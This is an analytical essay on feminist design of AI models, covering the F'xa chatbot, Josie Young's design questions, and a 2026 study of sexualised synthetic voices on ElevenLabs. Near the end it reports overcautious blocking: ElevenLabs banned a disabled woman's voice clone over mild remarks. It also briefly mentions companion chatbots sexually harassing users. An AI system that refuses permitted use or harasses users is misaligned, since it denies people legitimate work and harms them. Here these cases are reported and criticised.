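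That is a reasonable aim, but it assumes the videos affect viewers, and their paper reports no study of how anyone responded to them. A small experiment could have tested this. Half of a group of designers would watch AYA, all of them would write replies to the same insults, and judges would compare the replies without knowing who had watched. Bardzell also hoped generative work would do more than prompt reflection, since she wanted feminism to supply criteria for judging prototypes.

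Some later products resembled AYA, including the Lux and ActionAid add-ons for Alexa. Nothing suggests that their makers had seen the video, and by then the press and UNESCO had been asking companies for years to make their assistants reply more firmly.

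## F'xa, a chatbot built on feminist design principles

Unlike AYA and U, F'xa was a working chatbot that anyone with a phone could try. Feminist Internet, a non-profit that began as a student project at the University of the Arts London, made it in 2019 with the design studio Comuzi. The name, pronounced "Effexa", is a play on Alexa, but F'xa exchanges text messages with people to teach them about bias in AI and does no household tasks. Feminist Internet's *Welcome to F'xa* lists its three subjects as search engines, recruitment and voice assistants. The makers call F'xa feminist because they followed two sets of guidelines when they designed it, and they don't claim that the software holds feminist opinions. Some of its features can be traced through those guidelines to Bardzell's paper.

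### Young's questions

Josie Young wrote the older guidelines, the Feminist Chatbot Design Process, in 2017. She first interviewed people who worked on AI in London. They advised her that teams should raise ethical concerns at the start of a project, and wanted something to bridge the gap between technicians and social analysts. So she wrote questions for the whole team, including members who don't code, to answer before building anything. She drew on Bardzell's *Feminist HCI* and on ethical guidelines that the engineering association IEEE published in 2016.

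| Level | Subject | What the team has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Purpose and ecology | Does the chatbot meet a real need or address an injustice? Does it conflict with anything around it? |
| Strategic | Data | How will the team reduce bias in the training data? Does the company make money from users' data? |
| Team | Reflexivity | How do the members' values and place in society lead them to favour some options? |
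| User | Marginal user and participation | Which neglected user would benefit, and how can that person help to design the chatbot? |
| Design | Representation | Will the chatbot have a gender, and why? Could that encourage users to behave badly? |
| Design | Self-disclosure | What does the design assume about users, and can they see and change it? |

The question about a marginal user gives teams a quick way to apply Bardzell's pluralism. Embodiment is the only one of her six qualities with no question on the list. This matters little for a text chatbot, but a team designing a voice assistant could answer every question without checking whether the assistant recognizes the speech of people who stammer, unless the marginal user they chose had a stammer.

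Young tried the process at a half-day hackathon on social justice and young people's leadership. The questions about purpose and ecology influenced the design most, while those about the chatbot's gender needed more work, and she revised the list afterwards. The evidence that the process worked is her own judgement and participants' comments. No other team designed the same chatbot without the questions for comparison.

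### The feminist Alexa workshops

In 2018 Young and Feminist Internet adapted the process for "Designing a Feminist Alexa", a series of three-day workshops that Comuzi also worked on. Cooper's (2019) *Pany, Bud, Page, Essy, Pillow, B(o)(o), HiFuture and Egami* reports that over 40 art and design students took part and produced the eight prototypes named in its title. MA Narrative Environments' *Rhiannon Williams on Designing a Feminist Alexa* gives the two aims as meeting a meaningful need and promoting equality for women and other marginalised groups.

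B(o)(o) answers teenagers' embarrassing questions about puberty. HiFuture is for students who feel overwhelmed by the choices after university, and Egami uses a drag queen's voice to restore people's self-worth after they use social media. The students programmed all eight to confront abusive language.

None of these does Alexa's job. Charlotte Webb, a co-founder of Feminist Internet, told the design magazine AIGA Eye on Design that the plan had been to look at Alexa through a feminist lens. Alexa's character is so tied to the home that the students looked for a different purpose. This fits Young's finding that the question of purpose had the most effect at the hackathon. But choosing a different purpose left aside the harder problem of how an assistant should behave when its owner does want it to turn off the lights.

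The workshops also show how easily a team can design without enough participation from users. The students behind B(o)(o) designed it for an imaginary young person called Silva, who was uncomfortable about body hair, so Silva could not correct their understanding of the problem.

### A conversation with F'xa

F'xa's makers also used Feminist Internet's own standards, which adapt Young's process. In *How a feminist approach to design is the key to tackling bias*, Webb (2019) lists the standards' five areas as users, purpose, team bias, design and representation, and conversation design. Conversation design is the main addition to Young's process, and covers which responses would embody feminist values. The standards drop Young's data heading, which suits F'xa because it runs on a script and has no training data.

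Webb worked on F'xa with Alex Fefegha, the head of making at Comuzi, and Conor Rigby, a visual designer who drew it as a blinking eye. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel described a conversation with F'xa in *Alexa, are you making me sexist?* in June 2019.

F'xa never uses the word "I". Webb explains that people can form strong emotional attachments to bots that seem very human, and that avoiding the pronoun reminds them that they aren't talking to a person. When the conversation turned to companies that claim to be meeting demand for female voices, F'xa told Samuel that "F'xa's designers think technology companies have a responsibility" to challenge such preferences. Many chatbots would have said "I think" instead. Naming the designers makes clear whose opinion it is, so the reply serves both advocacy and self-disclosure.

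Samuel's article calls Siri "she" and F'xa "it", as F'xa's makers would have hoped, though one journalist's pronouns are weak evidence that the design works. F'xa still has a good deal of character, with a name that recalls Alexa's, a playful tone and frequent emojis. Webb says the emojis come in a range of skin tones to acknowledge that several people speak through F'xa, but human skin is an odd choice for a bot designed to remind people that it isn't human.

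Alexa Steinbrück, a developer in Leipzig who studies voice assistants, would go further. She told AIGA Eye on Design that designers should question why they personify assistants at all. She suggests having assistants stop using the first person and giving them pleasant synthetic voices that nobody would mistake for human. At one of her workshops, a team proposed representing an assistant as a mountain.

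The second decision concerns the makers' standpoint. Samuel learned from F'xa that its designers embody "different races, genders, gender identities, and ways of thinking". Few commercial assistants tell users anything about who wrote their lines, but Young's process calls for something more specific. Her example of a position that might bias a team is being white, left-wing, young, Australian and a woman. Users who know that about a designer can guess what she might overlook. F'xa's answer doesn't give them that kind of detail, and it presents the team's variety as a qualification. Samuel found the answer reassuring, whereas Bardzell wanted self-disclosure to create some critical distance between users and the software.

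Third, F'xa has no single definition of feminism. When Samuel asked what "feminist values" meant, the answer was that they "mean different things to different people", depending on who those people are and what other struggles they face. Asked to define AI, F'xa gives several definitions by people less prominent in the field, while Siri would return the top search result. This pluralism is easy to achieve in a chatbot whose purpose is to explain ideas. It would be harder to maintain in an assistant that has to act, because the assistant must choose one reply to an insult.

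F'xa's account of bias is less satisfactory. In one reply to Samuel, it defined a technology as biased against women when its designers had not considered whether it could encourage sexism. By that definition, a company that considered this carefully and still released a servile female assistant would have made an unbiased product. The definition does explain the makers' faith in questions, since a list of questions can at least ensure that designers think about sexism. F'xa gives a better answer in The Next Web's *This feminist chatbot challenges AI bias in voice assistants* (2019), where it describes biased systems as ones that reflect the prejudices of the people who write the code and choose the data.

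### One introduction, question by question

For example, suppose a pharmacy wants a voice assistant to remind customers to take their medicine. The team drafts the introduction "Hi, I'm Clara! I'm here to look after you." and then works through Young's questions.

| Subject | What the team realises | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and ecology | Customers need a reminder, and other people in the room will hear it | The introduction states the job and promises not to name the medicine |
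| Data | The pharmacy will keep a record of missed doses | Customers can find out who sees it |
| Reflexivity | Nobody on the team takes daily medicine, and they had all pictured a nurse | "Look after you" goes |
| Marginal user and participation | A man of 80 with poor hearing tries the drafts and loses track after three sentences | The details move to a settings command |
| Representation | Nobody can say why a reminder needs a woman's name | "Clara" and "I" go |
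| Self-disclosure | A reminder at eight assumes that everybody is up by then | The introduction gives the time and explains how to change it |

The new introduction might be "This is your pharmacy's automatic reminder. It will speak at eight every morning and won't name your medicine. To change the time or ask who sees your records, say 'settings'."

Each change follows from an answer, and a team that had only asked which voice customers like would not have thought of most of them. But the answers conflict. Telling people about the record of missed doses would have been more open, and the team made that information available only by command because the 80-year-old man could not follow a longer speech. He might also have liked Clara, in which case the answer about participation would be a reason to keep her and the answer about gender stereotypes a reason to drop her. Young's process has no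 rule for which should prevail, so the team again faces Bardzell's problem about advocacy.

A less willing team could answer every question on the list without changing anything. For example, it could explain the assistant's gender by writing "because customers prefer it."

### The complaint about guidance

Breslin and Wadhwa complained in 2018 that frameworks for bringing gender into design give designers too little guidance on how to do it. Reinhardt's *Searching for Structure* cites this complaint and tries to help by analysing the recommendations in three publications: Bardzell's paper, a 2021 paper on how HCI has thought about the body, and a 2023 book on diversity in computer science. Reinhardt groups the recommendations into basic motifs and rewrites them as questions for designers to reflect on. These questions may not satisfy designers who want instructions, and Reinhardt says that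 applying them in practice will require more research.

F'xa is a better answer because designers can see what some of the questions led to. "How will your chatbot remind the user it's not human?" is open-ended, and Webb's team answered it with a rule that other designers can easily follow, "never write 'I'." Another team might have settled for a disclaimer at the start of the conversation.

Other people have used the method. FutureLearn's *Design a Feminist Chatbot* is a four-week online course in which Webb and Fefegha teach people to choose whom a chatbot is for, write its script and build a prototype. The course page shows 5,987 enrolments but not how many people finished. Students at Goldsmiths, another London university, used the course to make a chatbot about how voice assistants respond to abuse. Each branch of their script covered what an assistant said in 2017, any problem with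 that response, whether the company had since changed it, and what the students would rather hear. They scripted the chatbot because one that learned from its users might have distorted the message.

F'xa partly addresses the complaint for small teams who write every line themselves. It is much less useful to a company whose assistant runs on a language model, because the company can instruct the model never to use "I" but can't check every reply before a customer reads it. Because F'xa is a text chatbot, its makers also avoided the most disputed decision, which voice to use.

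### What F'xa's makers did not have to face

Nobody seems to have measured F'xa's effect on its users. Schofield (2019) reports in *Understanding bias in AI with the help of a feminist chatbot* that Webb told Dazed magazine the aim was to simplify complex issues and bring them to life through conversation. A study could test this by giving half a class F'xa and the other half the same text as an ordinary web page, then asking both groups a month later what they remembered. Without the second group, a good result might only show that the text was well written.

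The evidence on similar chatbots is discouraging. *Civil Society Chatbots* (Toupin, 2024) cites research concluding that chatbots about gender-based violence may raise awareness but don't change behaviour. Chatbots can also attract a different audience from the one their makers imagined. Young men made up 93 per cent of the users of SnehAI, an Indian sexual health chatbot with the persona of a woman doctor, and some of them sent it violent questions. F'xa's users probably already cared about bias, since they had to seek the chatbot out.

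F'xa had some ties to business. It debuted in Boston at an event held by EY, the accounting and consulting firm, and Comuzi publicly thanked EY "for making this project happen". But F'xa had nothing to sell, so nobody lost money if a user disliked its opinions and left. The risk can be greater for a company with customers to lose. In *Exploring Misogyny Against Machines*, Beatrys and Peruzzo (2025) describe a "massive social media backlash" after a Brazilian advertising campaign ran a video on television and YouTube of a virtual assistant talking back to people who harassed it.

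Webb doubted that the big companies would change their business models, and thought it more productive to teach the designers who might one day work for them. Whether this works depends on how much say those designers get. Young's questions, for example, can't help a designer whose manager has already chosen the voice. In 2019, a collective called tendernet held workshops in the United States and Canada where participants used Bardzell's six qualities to imagine voice assistants. According to NYU ITP's *Every Voice Heard*, the participants asked how to argue for feminist ideas inside companies that don't share them.

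*Feminist automation* (2024), a study of F'xa and two other small independent chatbots, credits them with drawing users into discussing the risks of automation, but finds that they are limited by their dependence on other companies' platforms and by the difficulty of automating complex questions about overlapping inequalities. Beta, a Brazilian bot that helped people email members of parliament about an abortion bill, ran on Facebook Messenger and no longer replies to messages. F'xa had its own web page, which gave its makers more control but meant that people had to find it.

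### Newer tools

Webb describes a varied team behind F'xa but mentions no users who helped to design it. Feminist Internet corrected this weakness in its next chatbot, Maru, which advises girls on online harassment. Young people, mostly from poorer countries, helped to design Maru, a joint project with the charity Plan International. Maru links to its sources and keeps no data from conversations. Keeping no data protects girls who may be in danger, but it also prevents the makers from using the conversations to find out whether the advice helped.

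Many of the feminist AI projects that Victorian Women's Trust (2025) surveys, such as the Chilean chatbot SOF+IA, also support people who have experienced violence or harassment. The charity Chayn is developing a tool that helps survivors write requests to remove abusive images and fake accounts. In Catalyst's *Why we need feminist AI*, Chayn explains that the idea came from survivors, who often aren't taken seriously because they don't write like lawyers. A tool that drafts requests hardly needs a persona, so its designers may never have to decide whether it should sound like a woman.

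The Mozilla Foundation's *Designing critical feminist interventions* adds more to Young's process as a method for designers. It describes workshops on a chatbot for reporting gender-based violence, in which participants discussed bias in language models and which data should go to the police. Under the heading "veto power", they considered how much human oversight would be enough. For the chatbot, this meant designing a way for user feedback to shape it throughout its life, including monitoring and audits after release. Young's questions belong to the planning stage, which is adequate for a fixed script, but a system that generates its replies can go wrong in ways that nobody could have listed then.

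Young's process also lacks a way to check the answers. According to Victorian Women's Trust, Laura Alemany and colleagues in Argentina propose a tool that would lower the technical barriers to assessing bias in language software. If it works, the marginal users whom Young wants in the design team could test a model themselves. The paired test that Brennan and Cheong proposed in 2026 already does part of this for gender. A team that answers Young's question by giving its assistant a woman's name could use the test to see whether the name alone makes the replies more deferential, and then discuss the result rather than its intentions.

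## Sexualised AI voices on a commercial platform in 2026

Josie Young wrote her questions for a team that plans a chatbot together and can argue about its character, but by 2026 one person could create a character by describing it in a sentence. The synthetic speech company ElevenLabs generates new voices from written descriptions and offers ready-made characters such as "The Parisian Temptress" and "The Velvet Rogue". *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examines six of these characters from the standpoint of feminist HCI. The company offered equal numbers of men and women, but listeners described the men quite differently from the women.

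### A voice made to order

ElevenLabs sells voices as products in themselves, whereas Apple and Amazon gave their assistants voices so that people could set an alarm or play music more easily. According to ElevenLabs' *Introducing Voice Design v3*, a customer describes the speaker's age, accent, gender, tone and pace, and the software returns three voices. The customer keeps one, types what it should say, and can add giggles or sighs. ElevenLabs advertises this as needing "no studio booking". Google also sells a speech model that takes written directions. Its guide, quoted in Willison's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* (2026), gives a page of stage directions about a radio presenter in London for a few sentences of speech.

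To follow such a description, a model has to learn what a word like "warm" sounds like, and it can learn a stereotype in the process. Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026), in *The Sound of Silencing*, tested an earlier ElevenLabs model with ten prompts that named only a good quality, such as "a voice that sounds kind". They ran each prompt three times and played one-second clips to 60 listeners in the United States and Canada. Most listeners heard 26 of the 30 voices as male, including every voice meant to sound competent, confident, educated, intelligent or professional. The exceptions were one "friendly" voice and all three "kind" ones. Most listeners also heard 28 of the 30 as white.

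Most early voice assistants had female voices by default, while this model's voices were mostly male, but the stereotype is much the same. Companies chose a woman's voice when they wanted an obliging helper, and the model produced one when the prompt asked for kindness. The sample had only three voices per word, but all three "kind" voices were female, compared with one of the other 27, and that would rarely happen by chance.

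### Temptresses and servants

In 2025 the top three "emotional" categories on ElevenLabs' website included "seductive" and "sultry". According to Ross and colleagues, the voices in them almost always sounded female and had names like Natasha. In November 2026 ElevenLabs' *Seductive AI Voices* still had three voices, all women's. Newer categories such as "flirt", "temptress" and "submissive" each have two female and two male characters and show the prompt behind each one for customers to edit.

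The printed prompts come closer to Bardzell's self-disclosure than anything in Siri's settings. Customers can read and change the company's description of how a seductive woman sounds, and critics can quote it. ElevenLabs' *Submissive AI Voices* includes The Timid Assistant, a woman with a breathy tone who sounds "unsure of herself", and The Gracious Servant, a woman who ends her sentences as if asking for approval. Critics of Alexa had to argue from its manner that Amazon was selling servility, whereas ElevenLabs uses the word "submissive" in the heading. It also sells servile male voices, such as The Eager Pleaser, a man in his early twenties who says "um" a lot and always sounds close to apologising.

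### The listening study

Ross and colleagues took the most popular female and male voice from each of three categories, "flirt", "flirty" and "temptress". For comparison, they added two female and two male voices that ElevenLabs advertised for informative work, such as a news anchor and a documentary narrator. The six sexualised voices spoke the flirtatious scripts from ElevenLabs' website. All ten voices read extracts from the Rainbow Passage, a text about rainbows that speech clinicians ask patients to read aloud. If listeners still heard a voice as seductive when it read this passage, the words could not be the reason.

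The listeners were 120 people in the United States and Canada, in four groups:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Women attracted to women, exclusively or not | 40 |
| Women attracted only to men | 21 |
| Men attracted to men, exclusively or not | 34 |
| Men attracted only to women | 25 |

Each person heard 30 recordings and chose three adjectives for each from a list of 36. The researchers had sorted the adjectives into positive, negative, dominant, submissive and sexualised words, and a few belonged to two of these sets. Choosing words is quicker than rating each voice on many scales, and people don't have to agree on what a 4 out of 7 means. These were the shares of sexualised adjectives, such as "seductive" and "flirty", among all those that listeners chose for the six sexualised voices:

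| Voices | Flirtatious script | Rainbow Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 57% | 36% |
| Male | 46% | 18% |

Five of the 36 adjectives were sexualised, so people choosing at random would have picked one 14 per cent of the time. People chose sexualised adjectives for the male voices at close to that rate when the script was not flirtatious. The most common descriptions of two of the three men changed from words like "seductive" and "creepy" to "confident", "serious" and "intense". Two of the three women were most often described as "seductive", "sensual" and "intimate" whatever they read. Ross and colleagues suggest that the women kept sounding sexual because of their breathiness and sighs, which the female news anchor lacked.

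Across all the recordings, listeners chose dominant and positive words more often for male voices, and submissive and sexualised words more often for female ones. They chose negative words about equally often for both.

Pitch may explain some of the dominance. The sexualised male voices averaged 70 hertz, which is below the usual range of men's voices and about eight semitones lower than the informative ones, at 111. The sexualised female voices averaged 205 hertz, about half a semitone lower than the informative ones, at 211. People tend to hear low voices as dominant, so the men gained an advantage that the women did not. The prompts don't explain this difference in pitch. ElevenLabs' *Temptress AI Voices* describes The Midnight Enchantress, one of the women in the study, as "low and breathy", and the prompt for The Parisian Temptress also includes drops to a lower register. Flirting slowed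 both sexes equally, from 3.8 syllables a second to about 2.4.

Men attracted only to women reacted differently from the other groups to the flirtatious recordings. They chose more sexualised and fewer negative words for the female voices, and more positive words for the male ones. The difference in sexualised words would not survive a strict correction for the ten outcomes the researchers examined (five kinds of word for each gender of voice), but the other two differences probably would. Those two suggest that the voices please straight men most, but they are based on 25 men.

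In the optional comments, some listeners criticised the female voices for sounding as if they were trying too hard. One compared a voice to "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy". Another listener hated having marked only women's voices as annoying. Of the 62 negative comments about the male voices, 16 used words like "flat" or "dull", and seven used words like "threatening" or "predatory".

### Equal numbers and unequal portrayals

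ElevenLabs offers two female and two male voices in each of the newer categories, but equal numbers don't mean that it treats the sexes alike. In 2025, its *flirty AI voice generator* described The Sophisticated Charmer as "a charismatic hostess at an upscale lounge" who makes everybody feel interesting. The Velvet Rogue, the male voice that Ross and colleagues took from the same category, is "a successful entrepreneur who knows exactly what he wants". Both characters flirt, but the woman does so as part of a service job, while the man does so for his own benefit.

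The study can't separate the prompt's effect from the model's. If the woman's prompt described a meeker character, the model may simply have followed that description. The paired test that Brennan and Cheong devised for an AI event host could be adapted to separate the two effects. A tester would take the Velvet Rogue's prompt, change only the words that make him a man, generate several voices from each version and play them to listeners. If the female rogue still sounded breathy and high, the model would be the cause. Anybody with an ElevenLabs account could generate these voices in an afternoon.

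Listeners' own stereotypes are a third possible source, since people in Nass's experiments judged male and female voices differently even when they said the same words. Ross and colleagues had no recordings of human actors playing the same parts, so the word "amplify" in their title goes further than their evidence. Actors playing the temptress and the rogue might have produced the same gap, or a bigger one.

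The study's design also limits how far the result applies beyond these recordings. All six voices came from one platform, and all the listeners lived in North America. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between listeners but not between voices. Its very small p-values therefore make it likely that another 120 North Americans would react to these six voices in much the same way, but they are weak evidence of how people would react to the catalogue's other voices. With only three voices of each gender, one unusually breathy female voice could account for much of the gap.

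The list of adjectives may also have skewed the results in favour of the male voices. Its negative words included "creepy" and "annoying" but not "dull" or "boring", which some listeners called the male voices in their comments. Because these listeners had to choose three words from the list, they may have settled for "confident", which the researchers counted as both positive and dominant. These problems don't make it likely that the difference in sexualised words is an illusion, since the difference was larger when all the voices were talking about rainbows.

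### Sky

A voice can also sound flirtatious when its script isn't, which was part of the complaint about Sky, one of the first five voices of ChatGPT. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, with that voice, and the demonstration reminded many viewers of *Her*, the 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with an operating system played by Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". The comedian Desi Lydic said of the product that "you can really tell that a man built this tech" (Gerut, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*).

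According to the Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, a film director helped OpenAI write ChatGPT's replies. If a user asked it to be his girlfriend, it would answer that in matters of the heart it was "a cheerleader not a participant". Anyone who checked only this wording would have missed the tone that people were laughing about.

Johansson said that Altman asked to license her voice in September 2023, that she refused, and that he tried again days before the launch. Her lawyers wrote to OpenAI twice. The company suspended Sky on 19 May 2024 and apologised to her for poor communication, but denied copying her voice.

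The evidence mostly supports OpenAI's denial. OpenAI says it issued its casting call in May 2023 and held recording sessions that June and July, before it first approached Johansson. The Post's reporters saw documents and heard the hired actress's first voice test, which sounded identical to Sky. Her agent told them that nobody had mentioned Johansson or the film to her. Ross and colleagues are therefore mistaken to write in passing that OpenAI had apparently "deepfaked" a famous actress.

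Sky's voice did resemble Johansson's. For NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), a laboratory at Arizona State University used several AI models to compare Sky with about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98 per cent of the others. About a dozen actresses were as close or closer, and the models often ranked Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above her. OpenAI had asked for somebody "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" and received over 400 auditions, so it could easily have chosen a voice like Johansson's without trying to. It remains unexplained why Altman approached her again two days before the demonstration if the company already had the voice it wanted.

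The actress who voiced Sky said in a statement that the backlash felt personal because it was just her natural voice. OpenAI had promised to pay its actors for as long as it used their voices, so she may also have lost income when it suspended Sky. She stayed anonymous for her safety, while a famous woman with lawyers could get the voice withdrawn within days.

### Companion characters

Companion apps make fuller use of sexualised voices. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added animated characters to its Grok app, starting with Ani, a flirtatious anime-style young woman. Users talked to Ani aloud, and a rising affection score unlocked more revealing clothes for her. xAI soon added a brooding man called Valentine. As at ElevenLabs, adding a male character made the numbers more even but did not change the female character's sexualised role.

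ElevenLabs' *Flirt AI Voices* recommends its voices for "virtual companions", and an earlier page suggested flirty chatbots and dating apps. A buyer who puts The Parisian Temptress in such an app also needs a language model to write the lines, so one company may make the voice while another decides what the character agrees to. In the Siri case users harassed the assistant, but a chatbot can also harass its users. Namvarpour and colleagues, whose 2025 study Ross and colleagues cite, examined how users reacted when a companion chatbot sexually harassed them.

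The closest feminist design proposals concern robots. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Automating Sexual Injustice*, argues that makers of female sex robots take their scripts from pornography and ignore what women know about their own bodies. She wants them to draw on research into women's sexuality, involve disabled and LGBTQ+ people in the design, and build in refusals that no user can override. To test the last requirement, she says, an auditor only has to check whether any command cancels the robot's "no".

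That test would work for Ani, whose maker controls both the words and the voice. It doesn't fit a text-to-speech tool, which reads out whatever the customer types, including "yes". Her demand for evidence is easier to apply to ElevenLabs, which could ask women what they find seductive, or whether they recognise themselves in its temptress voices. Some listeners in the 2026 study have already given an answer.

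### Who gains and whose work it replaces

A voice generated from a prompt saves the customer the cost of an actor. ElevenLabs suggests that game developers start with placeholder voices and refine them later with "no recasting". In games and films, the Temptress voice therefore competes with actresses who might have played the part. An actress can turn a part down, ask for a line to change, or play a seductress as if she found the role funny, but the buyer alone directs the software.

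No actress could record answers to everything a user might say to a companion app, so the nearest human equivalent is a phone sex worker, who talks to one caller at a time, is paid and can hang up. Ross and colleagues make this comparison and write that "it is unclear that any human woman retains agency, control, or profits" from the synthetic performance.

Some people are paid for other voices on the platform. Publishers Weekly (2025), in a feature on ElevenLabs that relies on the company's own figures, reported that thousands of actors contribute to its voice library and that payments in the library's first year exceeded $1 million. If 2,000 people had shared $1 million, they would have averaged $500 each. A character generated from a prompt is even cheaper because there is no single contributor to pay, although the model learned to speak from recordings of people.

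Actors differ in how well they can protect themselves. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) reports interviews with 20 of them. Those in the strongest position had representatives and added contract clauses forbidding the use of their work for AI, while others accepted unclear terms and knew little about the technology. Such clauses only help if the client keeps to them. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) classifies the harms of synthetic speech using recorded incidents. It includes the lawsuit in which the actors Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage accuse the start-up Lovo of cloning and selling their voices. It also describes railway passengers who hear synthetic announcements derived from an actor's work and have no way of knowing this.

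Lehrman's case shows that the harm to actors isn't specific to women, but the study raises a feminist concern about it. If ElevenLabs' characters replace a thousand different performances of a seductive woman with a few, the actresses lose the work and audiences get a narrower idea of women.

### The case for sexual voices

Sexual content isn't sexist in itself, and feminists have good reason to be wary of companies that police it. Ross and colleagues accept that technology can help women explore their sexuality and help queer and trans people try out gender. A woman who writes erotic audio for other women, or a trans woman who wants to hear herself flirt in a voice she likes, would lose a useful tool if an assistant refused all sexual requests.

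Joyce Esser's experience shows the harm that overcautious rules can do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes how Esser, who lives in Britain and has motor neuron disease, used ElevenLabs to recreate her old voice from recordings. Vice's *Disabled Woman’s AI Voice Clone Was Banned After She Made It Say* reports that the company warned her about remarks such as one that mentioned her knickers, told her it would dismiss the warning, and banned her the next day. It later restored her account. A few months afterwards, the company gave customers more freedom with an invented voice than Esser had been given to tease someone in her own, offering The Sultry Enigma, a character who has "mastered the art of seduction through years of practice".

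Women can also sell or share their voices on their own terms. *When AI recreates the female voice, it also rewrites who gets heard* (Boon, 2026) mentions the musician Grimes, who released a clone of her voice in 2023 for others to use. This answers the objection about control, though few actresses have a famous voice to bargain with.

The 2026 study therefore does not support banning seductive voices. Its criticism is that these ones are so alike, and defenders of the tools ought to agree on that point, because they promise variety. Although ElevenLabs lists "gender-neutral" among the words its software understands, characters outside the two usual genders tend not to be human in this catalogue. The temptress category includes The Fae Prince, a man with an androgynous quality, and the one gender-neutral character that Ross and colleagues came across when they first explored the site was an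 ageless being called The abyssal echo.

ElevenLabs does not appear to have replied to the study publicly. In early December 2026 its site still offered at least four of the six characters that Ross and colleagues had tested. Since September it has had a new speech model, which *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes as better at conveying emotion, so results from the older model may not hold for it. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) gives people a way to report that somebody has used their voice without consent. The company also forbids sexual audio of real people who haven't agreed to it, according to *Non-Consensual Intimate Audio Prohibition* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such policies. These rules would have helped Johansson if somebody had cloned her voice, but they offer nothing to women who object to the Parisian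 Temptress, because that character isn't a particular real person.

Customers who dislike the Temptress can write their own voice, but the model limits what they can get. Research cited in *The Sound of Silencing* found that commercial systems often produced American or British accents even when users had asked for African, Indian or Australian ones. One listener in the 2026 study thought a supposedly French voice was Irish. To find out whether the same happens with sexuality and gender, researchers could ask people from each of the four groups of listeners to describe the voice *they* would find attractive, generate it, and see how many recognised what they had asked for.
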